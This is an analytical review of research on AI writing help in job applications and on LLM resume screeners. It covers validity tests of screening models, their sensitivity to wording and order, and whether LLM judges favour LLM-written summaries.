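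Employers relied slightly more on reviews instead. The link between a worker's review ranking and callbacks grew by 5%, while the link with offers didn't change. Reviews may be why overall hiring on the site held steady, but employers have no such reviews for graduates seeking a first job, and colleges have none for their applicants.

The tool may not have removed all signs of effort. Workers sent over 75% of their AI drafts within a minute of the click. When the same worker spent 3.5 minutes more on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, on a base of 0.6%. This is a correlation, and workers may spend longer on the jobs that suit them best. Still, it contrasts with Galdin and Silbert's finding that AI-written proposals scored lower on tailoring when workers spent longer on them. Perhaps the workers were adding something that employers noticed but the tailoring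 score didn't capture, such as a sensible question about the job.

The two teams used the same platform and partly the same months, so their results aren't independent. But they measured tailoring very differently. One used an LLM's judgement and the other counted shared words, so the result is unlikely to come from how either team scored the proposals.

### The evidence that better writing does no harm

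The strongest evidence on the other side is the 2021 experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues, in which a writing tool raised hiring by 8% and left employers' ratings about the same. This result fits the "clarity view" better than the "signaling view", and the experiment was well suited to distinguishing them. Treated workers didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the extra hires came from employers' decisions. Employers also didn't know about the tool, so they had no reason to discount good writing, and any who were inclined to mistake it for ability would have done so.

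Van Inwegen and colleagues used several measures to check whether employers were disappointed with the workers they hired. In the October 2023 revision, employers' private ratings, which the workers never saw, average 8.63 out of 10 for the control group and 8.56 for the treated group, a difference that chance could easily explain (the version quoted earlier has both near 8.84). About 8% of hired workers in each group got a second job from the same employer. Treated workers worked at least as many hours, and their written reviews were no less positive. Their public ratings were no lower, even for communication, where a polished resume might have misled employers most.

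There were too few extra hires to learn much about them from the overall average. If the tool didn't affect how employers rated everyone else, a gap of 0.08 would mean the extra hires averaged about 7.6, one point below the control group. The margin of error is wide, from roughly three points worse to one point better. The researchers made a similar calculation by resampling their data, and in under 10% of the results the extra hires were more than 2.4 points (one standard deviation) below the control group. They also calculate that the study could have detected a gap of 0.48 points between the two groups, but the extra hires would have had to be about 6.5 points worse to produce a gap that large.

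Pay offers a second test, because employers who had paid more for worse work should have been especially annoyed. Treated workers on hourly contracts earned $19.01 an hour, 10% more than the $17.25 earned by untreated workers. An increase that large is hard to believe. Workers didn't ask for more, so the researchers attribute the increase to a change in who got hired. But if it came entirely from the extra hires, those workers would have earned about $41 an hour. The tool may also have changed which treated workers got jobs, not just how many, or chance may have inflated the figure, which is barely statistically significant.

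The size of the hiring effect is also puzzling. The tool cut the error rate by 5%, and a typical 70-word resume had about 4.4 errors, so the tool removed roughly one error for every four or five resumes. In data from before the experiment, each extra error was associated with a 1.4% lower chance of being hired. The reduction in errors should therefore have raised hiring by about 0.3%, but the estimated increase was 8%. The tool also suggested changes to tone and word choice, which may explain the gap because an error count would mostly miss them. Treated resumes were easier to read, according to the version *Management Science* published in December 2025. Alternatively, the true effect may be near the bottom of the margin of error, which runs from 3% to 13%.

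The published abstract is also more cautious than the working paper, which presents a model where better writing "does not signal ability". In the journal, van Inwegen and colleagues call writing "an imperfect signal of ability" that also helps employers see what a worker can do. Two of the three researchers received funding from the platform.

### When better writing clarifies ability and when it conceals it

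The model in the working paper shows what has to be true for writing help to be harmless. Suppose there are 100 workers, and the 50 able ones produce $30 an hour while the rest produce $10. Able workers can show their ability by putting effort into their resumes, though this is much harder for some of them, for reasons unrelated to how well they work, such as their first language. Less able workers can't write a resume that shows high ability, however hard they try.

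Suppose 20 of the able workers write clear resumes and earn $30 an hour. Employers can't distinguish the other 80 people, 30 of whom are able, so they pay each of them the group's average, $17.50. A writing tool then helps another 20 able workers write clearly. Their pay rises to $30, and pay for the remaining 60 people falls to $13.33. Employers now hire more confidently, and on average they get what they pay for both before and after the change. The less able workers lose about $4 an hour because fewer able people remain in their group to raise the average.

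The result reverses if the spelling checker is replaced with an LLM that can write a convincing resume for anyone, because less able workers can then produce clear resumes too. If 30 of them use it, employers see 70 clear resumes, of which 40 come from able workers, and the average worker behind those 70 produces $21.43 an hour. Employers who keep paying $30 will get less than they pay for, and once they lower their offers, the able workers lose what the clear resume had earned them.

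Better writing therefore makes ability easier to judge when poor wording was obscuring the relevant facts, as with the accountant who wrote "collected unpaid customer invoices" and meant accounts receivable. It makes ability harder to judge when the employer was learning from the work that went into the text, or when the tool adds false claims. Galdin and Silbert similarly distinguish writing to inform from writing to persuade. They suggest that LLMs could even improve matching where jobs are plentiful, because workers would use them to explain which jobs they want. But when 60 people are after the same job, all of them will say they want it, which won't help the employer choose among them.

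A resume is useful mostly for the facts it lists, such as past employers, dates and skills. An employer can check many of these, and people used to write one resume and send it everywhere. A letter or proposal for a particular job contains fewer facts, and much of its value lay in the applicant having written it for that job. The tool in the 2021 experiment corrected workers' general profiles but not the cover letters they had to send with each application, so employers who read a corrected profile also had an uncorrected letter. The experiment can't show what happens when applicants get help with the letter as well, and it took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

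This largely but not fully reconciles the two sets of results. On Freelancer.com, employers placed no detectable value on general writing quality once tailoring was taken into account, whereas in the experiment, general improvements in writing helped people get hired. The Freelancer.com data cover only coding jobs, where employers may forgive clumsy English, while the experiment covered every kind of work on its platform, most commonly design and writing.

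For writing jobs, an application's clarity can't be separated from its value as a signal of ability, because the application is also a sample of the work. Van Inwegen and colleagues accept that good writing could be a real signal for these jobs, but they had too few hired writers to test this. Employers hiring copywriters lose the most information when applicants use an LLM to write their letters, unless the copywriters will use the same LLM on the job.

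## Whether machine screeners judge qualifications or wording

It is hard to check whether a screener picks the right applicants, because employers never find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job. Comparing the screener's choices with recruiters' choices doesn't solve this, since recruiters make mistakes too. Castleman and colleagues avoid the problem by writing pairs of resumes so that they know the right answer in advance.

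Suppose the accountant who has done all five things in the posting now lists them clearly on her resume. If a copy leaves out SQL but is otherwise identical, anyone hiring for that job should choose the original, because it has everything the copy has and more. We don't need to know how much SQL matters or how good an accountant she would be. If another copy describes the same five things in different words, under a different name, a screener should rate it and the original as a tie.

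The first kind of pair tests criterion validity, the degree to which a screener prefers the candidate with better job-relevant qualifications. The second kind tests discriminant validity, the degree to which it ignores what is irrelevant to the job. If $S$ is a set of unequal pairs, $E$ a set of equal pairs, and $P$ the screener's answer, then

$$\text{criterion validity}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(c^+,c^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\bigl[P(c^+,c^-)=c^+\bigr]$$

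$$\text{discriminant validity}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(c_A,c_B)\in E}\mathbb{1}\bigl[P(c_A,c_B)=\bot\bigr]$$

Here $c^+$ is the stronger candidate, $\bot$ means the screener abstains by declaring a tie, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each score is the share of pairs the screener gets right. A screener that picked a candidate at random would score 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while one that always abstained would score 0 and 1, so neither score is very informative alone.

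The method can't handle a pair in which one accountant knows SQL and the other knows regulatory reporting. Recruiters face that kind of choice all the time, so a good score is necessary but doesn't show that a screener is good at hiring.

### Picking the stronger candidate

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse for 25 job titles, mostly in technology. For each one, LLMs listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base resume that met exactly the required ones. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of resumes, partly because models may favour their own text, a tendency that *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) investigates.

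The researchers read 80 of the pairs, removed four that had errors, and dropped unequal pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. These corrections changed each model's criterion validity by at most 0.03. Each model then received a job description and two resumes in random order, and could answer "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN".

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three apart | Discriminant validity, software engineers |
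|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The criterion validity columns average the results on Gemini's and Claude's resumes. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of the nine models, averaging 0.96 across the three sizes of qualification gap. Nearly every model did well when the candidates were three qualifications apart. When they were only one apart, even Claude Sonnet 4 got one pair in ten wrong. Such small gaps are probably common among serious applicants for a competitive job.

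For the median model, 93% of errors were failures to choose between the candidates, and the rest were choices of the weaker one. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. Abstaining is the milder error, but a shortlist still has to put tied applicants in some order. In a system like Greenhouse's, the stronger applicant's place could then depend on when she applied.

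Some of these errors are debatable. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence in the summary about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models called it a tie, as many recruiters would. In another, one candidate had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The posting accepted "equivalent practical experience" in place of a degree, so abstaining was more defensible than it looks. The scores for small gaps probably understate the models' accuracy slightly.

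These results may also be too favorable because resumes written by LLMs are tidier than real ones. When the researchers repeated the test with real resumes from a Reddit forum, which they edited to add or remove qualifications, average criterion validity for software engineers fell by 0.09. It fell by 0.06 when they switched from software engineers to nurse practitioners.

### Calling equal candidates equal

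Because the equally qualified candidates in each pair also had different names or awards that indicated race and gender, wording alone can't explain why a model wrongly chose one over the other. Models abstained less often when an award stated the candidate's group than when only a name suggested it, so demographic cues explain at least some of the failures to abstain.

When a model calls a tie between two resumes with different wording and names, neither difference was enough to make it choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 99% of the software engineering pairs. It also usually found the stronger candidate when there was one, so it wasn't simply abstaining whenever it could. Llama 3.3 70B's 96% tie rate is much less impressive, because the model also failed to pick the stronger candidate in more than half of the pairs that differed by one qualification.

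This is fairly good evidence that rewording a software engineer's resume wouldn't have helped much with the best models of 2025, at least when the models compared two resumes side by side and could declare a tie. The same may not be true for other jobs, since GPT-5 called 98% of the software engineering pairs ties, but only 84% of the pairs for nurse practitioners and just under two thirds of those for wind turbine technicians.

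The wording of the employer's instructions to the screener also affects the results. When an LLM rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, Claude Sonnet 4's discriminant validity fell from 0.95 to 0.72. A person's rephrasing raised Gemma 3 12B's discriminant validity from 0.37 to 0.89 but cut its criterion validity from 0.96 to 0.69. Applicants can't see these instructions, so advice on writing for an AI screener may be right for one employer and wrong for another that uses the same model.

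### Changing the presentation and nothing else

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, isolate presentation more cleanly. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs, and invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. The 102 candidates differ in skills, years of experience and achievements.

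Each candidate has a plain bulleted resume and four altered versions. The first adds redundant summary language, the second turns the bullets into paragraphs, and the third has the smoother tone of AI-polished prose. The fourth puts lines out of order to imitate the damage a poor parser does. Names and awards are not part of the comparison.

A program then checked that each version still contained the required facts, added no skill from the job's list that the candidate lacked, and didn't reveal which tier the candidate belonged to. Of the 510 resumes, 505 passed. The check could still miss exaggeration that leaves the required facts in place, such as changing "helped" to "led".

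The models scored each resume separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores afterwards. If candidates $i$ and $j$ have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the decision $D(i,j)$ is the sign of $s_i-s_j$: plus if $i$ is ahead, minus if $j$ is ahead, and zero if they tie. Validity here is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scores higher. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when only the presentation changes,

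$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(i,j,a)}\mathbb{1}\bigl[D_a(i,j)\neq D_0(i,j)\bigr],$$

where $D_0$ is the decision on the plain resumes, $D_a$ is the decision after change $a$, and $M$ is the number of comparisons, here 1,000.

Suppose two accountants' plain resumes score 72 and 70. An LLM then polishes both, and the scores become 73 and 75. This counts as a flip because the second accountant is now ahead. The flip isn't necessarily a mistake, because if the second accountant is better qualified, the new ranking is the correct one.

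Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the six LLMs at ranking candidates, with a validity of 0.781, but it still flipped 29.6% of its decisions when nothing about the candidates had changed. Mistral-7B had a validity of 0.644 and a flip rate of 41.4%. Flip rates across the six models ranged from 28.5% for Llama-3.2-3B to 45.6% for Gemma-2-2B.

Two programs that only count words flipped just 4% and 5% of decisions. Chen and Xiao deliberately kept many of the job's key phrases in every version, so the programs had little to react to, and the low rates don't show that keyword matching is robust to tailoring. If they had replaced "accounts receivable" with "collected unpaid customer invoices", the programs would have reacted strongly. The programs also ranked unequal candidates correctly slightly less than half the time.

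### How much the flip rate overstates

Chen and Xiao describe flips as reversals, but their rule also counts any move into or out of a tie. For example, a pair that first scores 70 and 70 and later scores 71 and 70 counts as a flip.

Many of the flips for Llama-3.1-8B were probably ties forming or breaking rather than full reversals. The paper also reports Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. Without ties, $\tau$ equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that switch places, so a flip rate of 29.6% would give about 0.41. The reported average for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.755, which is much closer to the original order.

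Comparisons between equally qualified candidates also inflate the flip rate. Six candidates make 15 possible pairs, and in three of those pairs both candidates come from the same tier. Over 17 occupations that gives 255 pairs, the number Chen and Xiao report, so about a fifth of the comparisons seem to have no right answer. A flip in one of these doesn't harm the employer, though it may matter a great deal to the two applicants. But even if all of them flipped, about 12% of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions on unequal pairs must have changed as well, and about 26% of Mistral-7B's.

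For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports that parser damage flipped 47% of decisions, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and padding 25%. Parser damage isn't tailoring, so an average that includes it reflects software faults more than applicants' tailoring. Qwen was also barely better than chance at ranking candidates, so this order may not hold for other models.

All six LLMs date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a single graphics card. A large employer may well use a better model, and the gap between small and large models in Castleman and colleagues' results suggests that this matters. Chen and Xiao's study shows that these models are sensitive to framing, meaning that their judgements change when the wording changes and the qualifications don't. Because no recruiters scored the resumes, the study can't show that the models are more sensitive than people.

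### When one applicant tailors alone

Chen and Xiao made the same change to both resumes in each pair. That is a reasonable way to test stability, but it doesn't show an applicant what happens if she polishes her resume and her rivals don't.

These questions can have very different answers. Let $\delta_i$ be the number of points that polishing adds to candidate $i$'s score. If candidates $i$ and $j$ both polish, the gap between their scores changes by $\delta_i-\delta_j$, but if only $i$ polishes, it changes by $\delta_i$. If polishing added exactly five points to every resume, the flip rate would be zero, yet anyone who polished alone would gain five points on everyone else. If it instead moved scores up or down at random, the flip rate would be high, but the average applicant would gain nothing from polishing.

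In the example above, if only the second accountant polishes, he takes the lead, 75 to 72. If only the first accountant polishes, she extends her lead to 73 against 70. Each has a reason to polish whatever the other does, because polishing raises both scores in the example. The flip rate doesn't show whether polishing usually raises scores. Chen and Xiao's models scored every version separately, so the average change for each kind of edit could be calculated from those scores, but the paper doesn't report it.

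Some evidence from interviews suggests that LLMs consistently favor confident wording. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared two versions of answers to 100 interview questions. The content was the same, but one version hedged with phrases like "I think" and "it seems". Seven LLMs gave the hedged answers an average of 2.61 out of 5 and the confident ones 3.28, and every model scored the confident answers higher. However, a resume has less room for hedging than a spoken answer, and an interviewer might reasonably take "I think" as a sign of doubt.

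In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) asked the free versions of chatbots available in June 2025 to rate two people from the service industry for a job as a finance director. One resume was well written but had nothing to do with finance. The other was full of finance terms used in absurd ways, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the first resume 15 out of 100 and the second 92. The slower version of Mistral's LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both resumes low scores, and GPT-4o's response described the second as reading like satire or nonsense.

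The two resumes differed in more than their finance terms, so those terms may not explain the whole gap, but nothing else is likely to explain 77 points. When Webster tested the models with ordinary resumes, the same ones did well and the same ones did badly. For a job in human resources, GPT-4o gave a human resources manager 83 and a finance manager 24, while Grok 3 gave them 92 and 89. At least in mid-2025, some chatbots rewarded empty wording much more than others.

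Webster also found that scores can vary when the same resume is rated repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of one resume had a standard deviation of almost 30% of their average. If an applicant edits a resume and a chatbot then scores it higher, the increase may be random variation.

### Whether newer models are steadier

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied Castleman and colleagues' approach to newer models. They took 14 Indian job descriptions, from software and law to surgery and teaching, and wrote 15 resumes for each: one that met the requirements, seven with required qualifications removed and seven with preferred ones added. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B), each judged all 210 resumes 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations in total.

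When the models scored resumes out of 100, they usually gave lower scores to resumes that were missing required qualifications. Removing one required qualification lowered the average score in 79% to 100% of the jobs, depending on the model, and removing three lowered it in 93% to 100%. Pass-or-fail decisions were much less responsive. With three required qualifications removed, Nemotron-3-Ultra became less likely to shortlist the candidate in only 14% of the jobs, and even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most responsive model, did so in 86%. When a software engineer's resume lost three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3 cut the average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the resume every time.

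Asking about each qualification separately didn't always help. When asked whether specific qualifications were present, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removed requirements, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. Products that use an LLM to identify skills and fixed code to compute the score depend on this kind of check.

Removing SQL from the software engineer's resume lowered its score by 4 to 20 points, depending on the model, but adding Docker, a preferred skill, raised it by only about 1 or 2. If polishing a resume raised its score by even three points, it would affect the result more than knowing Docker. Roy and colleagues didn't test this, because they never reworded a resume while keeping the qualifications the same.

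Two other irrelevant changes were tested. Surnames associated with different castes made no significant difference on average, but the gaps between some individual names were large. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same resume 55 under one surname and 78 under another. When models compared two resumes, the order had a big effect. All four models chose the stronger resume more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first.

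In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a small advantage for the applicant listed first, about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. They tested five other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the direction of the bias may depend on the model or the instructions. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. Most of the 2025 models did worse with equal pairs, but this test was easier because the rest of the text was identical.

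In Roy and colleagues' study, specialists in several of the fields also compared pairs of resumes in which one qualification had changed, with the edit highlighted. They agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgements. In Castleman and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the intended order about 90% of the time on one-qualification gaps, without highlighting. The two studies used different jobs and resumes, so this doesn't show that the model is better than the specialists. It does suggest that some of the model errors counted in these studies are cases where sensible people would disagree.

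Newer and larger models are generally better at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones, and the best models of 2025 rarely chose between reworded resumes for software engineers. Neither of the 2026 audits of newer models tested whether they are less affected by changes in wording, so this is still unknown. Researchers could find out by giving these models Chen and Xiao's resumes and changing only one resume in each pair.

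## Whether language models favour applications written by language models

An employer's LLM may judge text that the same LLM wrote for an applicant. If the model rates its own text above equivalent text from people or other models, it has a self-preference bias, and an applicant's choice of chatbot can affect whether she gets an interview. The main test of this in hiring is *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, which Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang released in August 2025 and revised in February 2026.

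### Choosing between two summaries

Xu, Li and Jiang started with resumes that real job seekers wrote on the site LiveCareer before LLMs were common. They dropped those without a usable summary (the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves), which left 2,245 resumes from 24 occupations. They then removed each summary and had an LLM write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the resume.

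The same LLM then received both summaries in random order and had to choose the candidate with the stronger resume, answering only "A" or "B". The prompt included neither the rest of the resume nor a job description. The seven main models, all from 2023 and 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. The study also tested two much smaller Llama models to see whether the bias depends on model size.

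The study measures bias as the difference between two selection rates. If a model picks its own summary with probability $p$, it picks the other one with probability $1-p$, so the gap is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

If a model picks its own summary 90 times out of 100 and the other summary 10 times, the gap is 80 points. The gap is zero if it picks each summary equally often.

After adjusting for the quality of the writing, the latest version of the study reports a gap of 67 to 82 points for every main model except Mistral 7B, which had a gap of 28. The models other than Mistral therefore chose their own text about 83% to 91% of the time. Readers often mistake the gap for the selection rate. Maryland Today's *AI Used in Hiring Is Biased Toward Itself* calls the figures "self-preference rates", and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, by Nicolò Pagan and colleagues,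 cites the study as finding that models favour their own resumes 67% to 82% of the time. The study adds to the confusion by describing an unadjusted gap of 98 points as "98% more likely", when a model with that gap picks its own text 99 times for every time it picks the human's.

The numbers also differ between versions. The August 2025 abstract gives 68% to 88%, and the October 2025 conference abstract gives 68% to 92%. The figures below come from the latest version.

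### How much of the gap is better writing

A model could prefer its own summaries because they are better. In one example from the study's appendix, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person adds two languages, Microsoft Office, a degree from Ohio State University and four previous jobs. All of that was elsewhere in the resume, but the judge saw only the summaries, so the applicant looked better qualified in GPT-4o's version. A recruiter who saw only the two summaries might well have made the same choice.

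Length may matter too. The models had to write between 30 and 80 words, but a quarter of the human summaries had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three.

Xu, Li and Jiang tried to adjust for quality with a regression that includes features such as word count, tone, use of pronouns and similarity to the rest of the resume. The coefficient $\beta$ on the model's own text then gives the gap for two summaries that match on all of those features:

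$$\text{gap}=\frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}.$$

For GPT-4o, $\beta$ is 2.305, and $e^{2.305}$ is about 10. GPT-4o therefore picks its own text about ten times as often as the human's, or 91% of the time against 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points.

This adjustment could be too small or too large. Similarity to the resume is a rough measure of how many useful facts a summary contains, so the 82 points probably still include some of the advantage of better content. But if GPT-4o favours its own text because of its tone, a regression that controls for tone removes part of the bias it is meant to measure. There is also little data on exceptions, since a model with an unadjusted gap of 98 points picked the human summary in only about 22 of the 2,245 pairs.

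A second experiment deals with the extra facts more directly. Each model revised the applicant's own summary instead of writing one from the resume, with instructions to improve the wording without adding or removing claims. The table gives the adjusted gaps for both experiments, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Model | Gap, new summary | Own text chosen | Gap, revised summary | Own text chosen |
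|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 91% | 49 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 89% | 69 | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 89% | 47 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 86% | 64 | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 84% | 54 | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 83% | 63 | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 64% | 26 | 63% |

The revised summaries are the fairer test and are closer to what many applicants do. With them, the preference is weaker but still strong. In the study's example, GPT-4o changed very little. It turned "customer service expertise" into "experience in customer service" and added the missing noun "professional" to the first sentence. Some of these edits are small improvements, so a person who had to choose might also prefer the revised version.

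Xu, Li and Jiang paid 18 annotators, recruited through the research site Prolific, to judge 30 pairs of summaries each without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers then compared how often each model chose its own summary when the annotators preferred it with how often it chose the applicant's when they preferred that one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B all favoured their own summaries, even in pairs where the annotators preferred the applicant's.

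This is the study's best evidence that quality doesn't explain the whole preference, but the sample is small. Three annotators handled each comparison, so each result is based on at most 90 pairs. For one comparison between two models, the study reports a bias of 12.9 points with a margin of error of about half a point, but with so few pairs the margin should be more like 10 or 20 points. The annotators also weren't necessarily recruiters, and they could open the full resume, which the models never saw.

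### One model's text against another's

A model that prefers its own text to a human's could be favouring LLM writing in general. Xu, Li and Jiang tested this by having GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B choose between their own summaries and each other's, with mixed results.

When the models revised summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 23 points, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's text, by 21 points. Self-preference can account for only the small difference between these margins. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also both favoured Llama's revisions, by 25 and 33 points respectively.

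Averaging the two judges' gaps in favour of their own text cancels out any preference they share. For the three pairs of models, this leaves between 1 and 7 points of self-preference with revised summaries, and between −3 and 9 with new ones. These rough averages are far smaller than the gaps against human text. In late 2024, an applicant who used an LLM had a large advantage with these judges over one who didn't, but using the same LLM as the employer added little.

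Both hiring studies cite Laurito and colleagues (2025), who found that LLMs favoured LLM-written text over human-written text in several kinds of decision. This suggests that the preference is a general one.

### Why a model might prefer its own text

Xu, Li and Jiang suspect that models recognise their own writing. They cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. That correlation could have another cause, and Xu, Li and Jiang didn't test whether the models in their study could recognise their own summaries.

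Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. A model that chooses its own wrong answer to a maths question over a correct one may be biased, or it may not know how to solve the problem. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model and asked the first model to choose again.

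On one set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 54%, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers, which leaves 20 points for self-preference. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge was assessing another model's answer.

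In the same research, the task closest to summarising resumes was summarising news. On that task, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than they chose other models' inferior ones. This weakens the case for self-recognition, because the 2024 research relied partly on the same news tasks. But the control replaces one LLM's text with another's, so it can't show why models prefer LLM text to human text.

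If models favour their own writing because they recognise it, telling a model that it wrote a text should affect its score. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested this by putting the judge's own name on cybersecurity plans written by other models. Over 108 comparisons, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not change their scores on average. Pagan and colleagues cite Saraf and colleagues (2025), who found that labels moved preferences by up to 50% and that Gemini favoured text falsely attributed to Claude. Labels may matter in some settings, but resumes rarely name the model that wrote them.

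A model might also favour text that is easy for it to predict, whoever wrote it. A person who happens to write like a chatbot would then benefit too. Neither hiring study measured how predictable each text was to the judges, so this remains a guess.

The best evidence on what causes this preference in hiring points to ordinary features of style. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for ten real job postings, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the judges were newer than those in the earlier study, and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the judges saw only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advert most, nearly three times as strongly as readability, which came second.

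GPT-4o mini's letters were the most similar to the adverts and the second most popular, after Gemini 3.5 Flash's. But as a judge, GPT-4o mini gave that similarity less weight than any other model did, so its own preferences don't explain its letters' success. Once the researchers accounted for features like these, the model that had written a letter made almost no difference to its predicted score. The judges seem to have mostly rewarded tailoring. An applicant who matched the advert by hand might get much of the same benefit, though the study had no human-written letters to test this.

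### Two attempts to reduce the bias

Xu, Li and Jiang tested two remedies on the summaries written from scratch. In the first, they instructed the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the resume and to focus only on content quality. In the second, they combined the original judge's vote with those of the two smallest Llama models, which had shown little or no self-preference.

| Judge | Original gap | With the instruction | With the vote |
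|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 (26% lower) | 30 (63% lower) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 (62% lower) | 23 (71% lower) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 (17% lower) | 29 (60% lower) |

The instruction is easy to add, but it worked well for only one of the three models. With it, GPT-4o still chose its own summary about 80% of the time. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that self-recognition plays a part. But the improvement might equally come from the second half of the instruction, which tells the model to concentrate on content.

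The vote looks more effective, but much of its effect may be noise. On these pairs, the two small models chose their own text 49% and 56% of the time, not far from tossing a coin. Suppose they really did toss coins. The original judge would then be outvoted only when both coins went against it, which happens a quarter of the time. If the judge picks its own text with probability $p$, the panel picks it with probability

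$$\tfrac{3}{4}p+\tfrac{1}{4}(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{2}p,$$

and the gap is exactly half what it was. GPT-4o's 82 points would fall to 41 without anyone having judged the resumes more fairly.

Coin tosses would also halve the judge's ability to tell good candidates from bad ones. A judge that picks the stronger candidate 90% of the time alone would do so only 70% of the time in a panel with coin tosses. The small models may be better than coins at spotting a stronger candidate, but the study doesn't report how well the panel did when candidates had different qualifications, which an employer would need to know before using it.

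### From forced choices to shortlists

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. In every round they entered five candidates twice each, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge then picked four of the ten entries for interview. Without bias, an average of two would have human summaries. Averaged over three judges, candidates with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Sales and accounting had some of the largest gaps, while agriculture and car-related jobs had some of the smallest.

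The study doesn't give the formula behind these percentages. If 60% means the judge's summaries were 1.6 times as likely to be selected, they took about 2.5 of the four places and the human ones took 1.5. If it means a difference of 60 percentage points between selection rates, which is how the study's main measure works, the split was 3.5 to 0.5.

The simulation makes the bias matter more than it usually would. Half of the applicants use the employer's model and the other half use no LLM. If most applicants now use some LLM, the more relevant comparison is between different models' text, where the preferences were small and inconsistent. The judge again receives only summaries, and its instructions mention "the role" without describing it. Every candidate also competes against a copy of herself, so often little except the wording differs between the two.

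Forced choices have a similar problem, because they show how often a model prefers a text but not how strongly. Suppose a model would give an accountant's summary 7.0 out of 10 and its own version 7.1. If it has to choose between them, it picks its own version every time, a gap of 100 percentage points. If it scores her against other applicants, the extra 0.1 will rarely matter. When Castleman and colleagues' tests allowed ties, the best models usually declared one between equally qualified software engineers.

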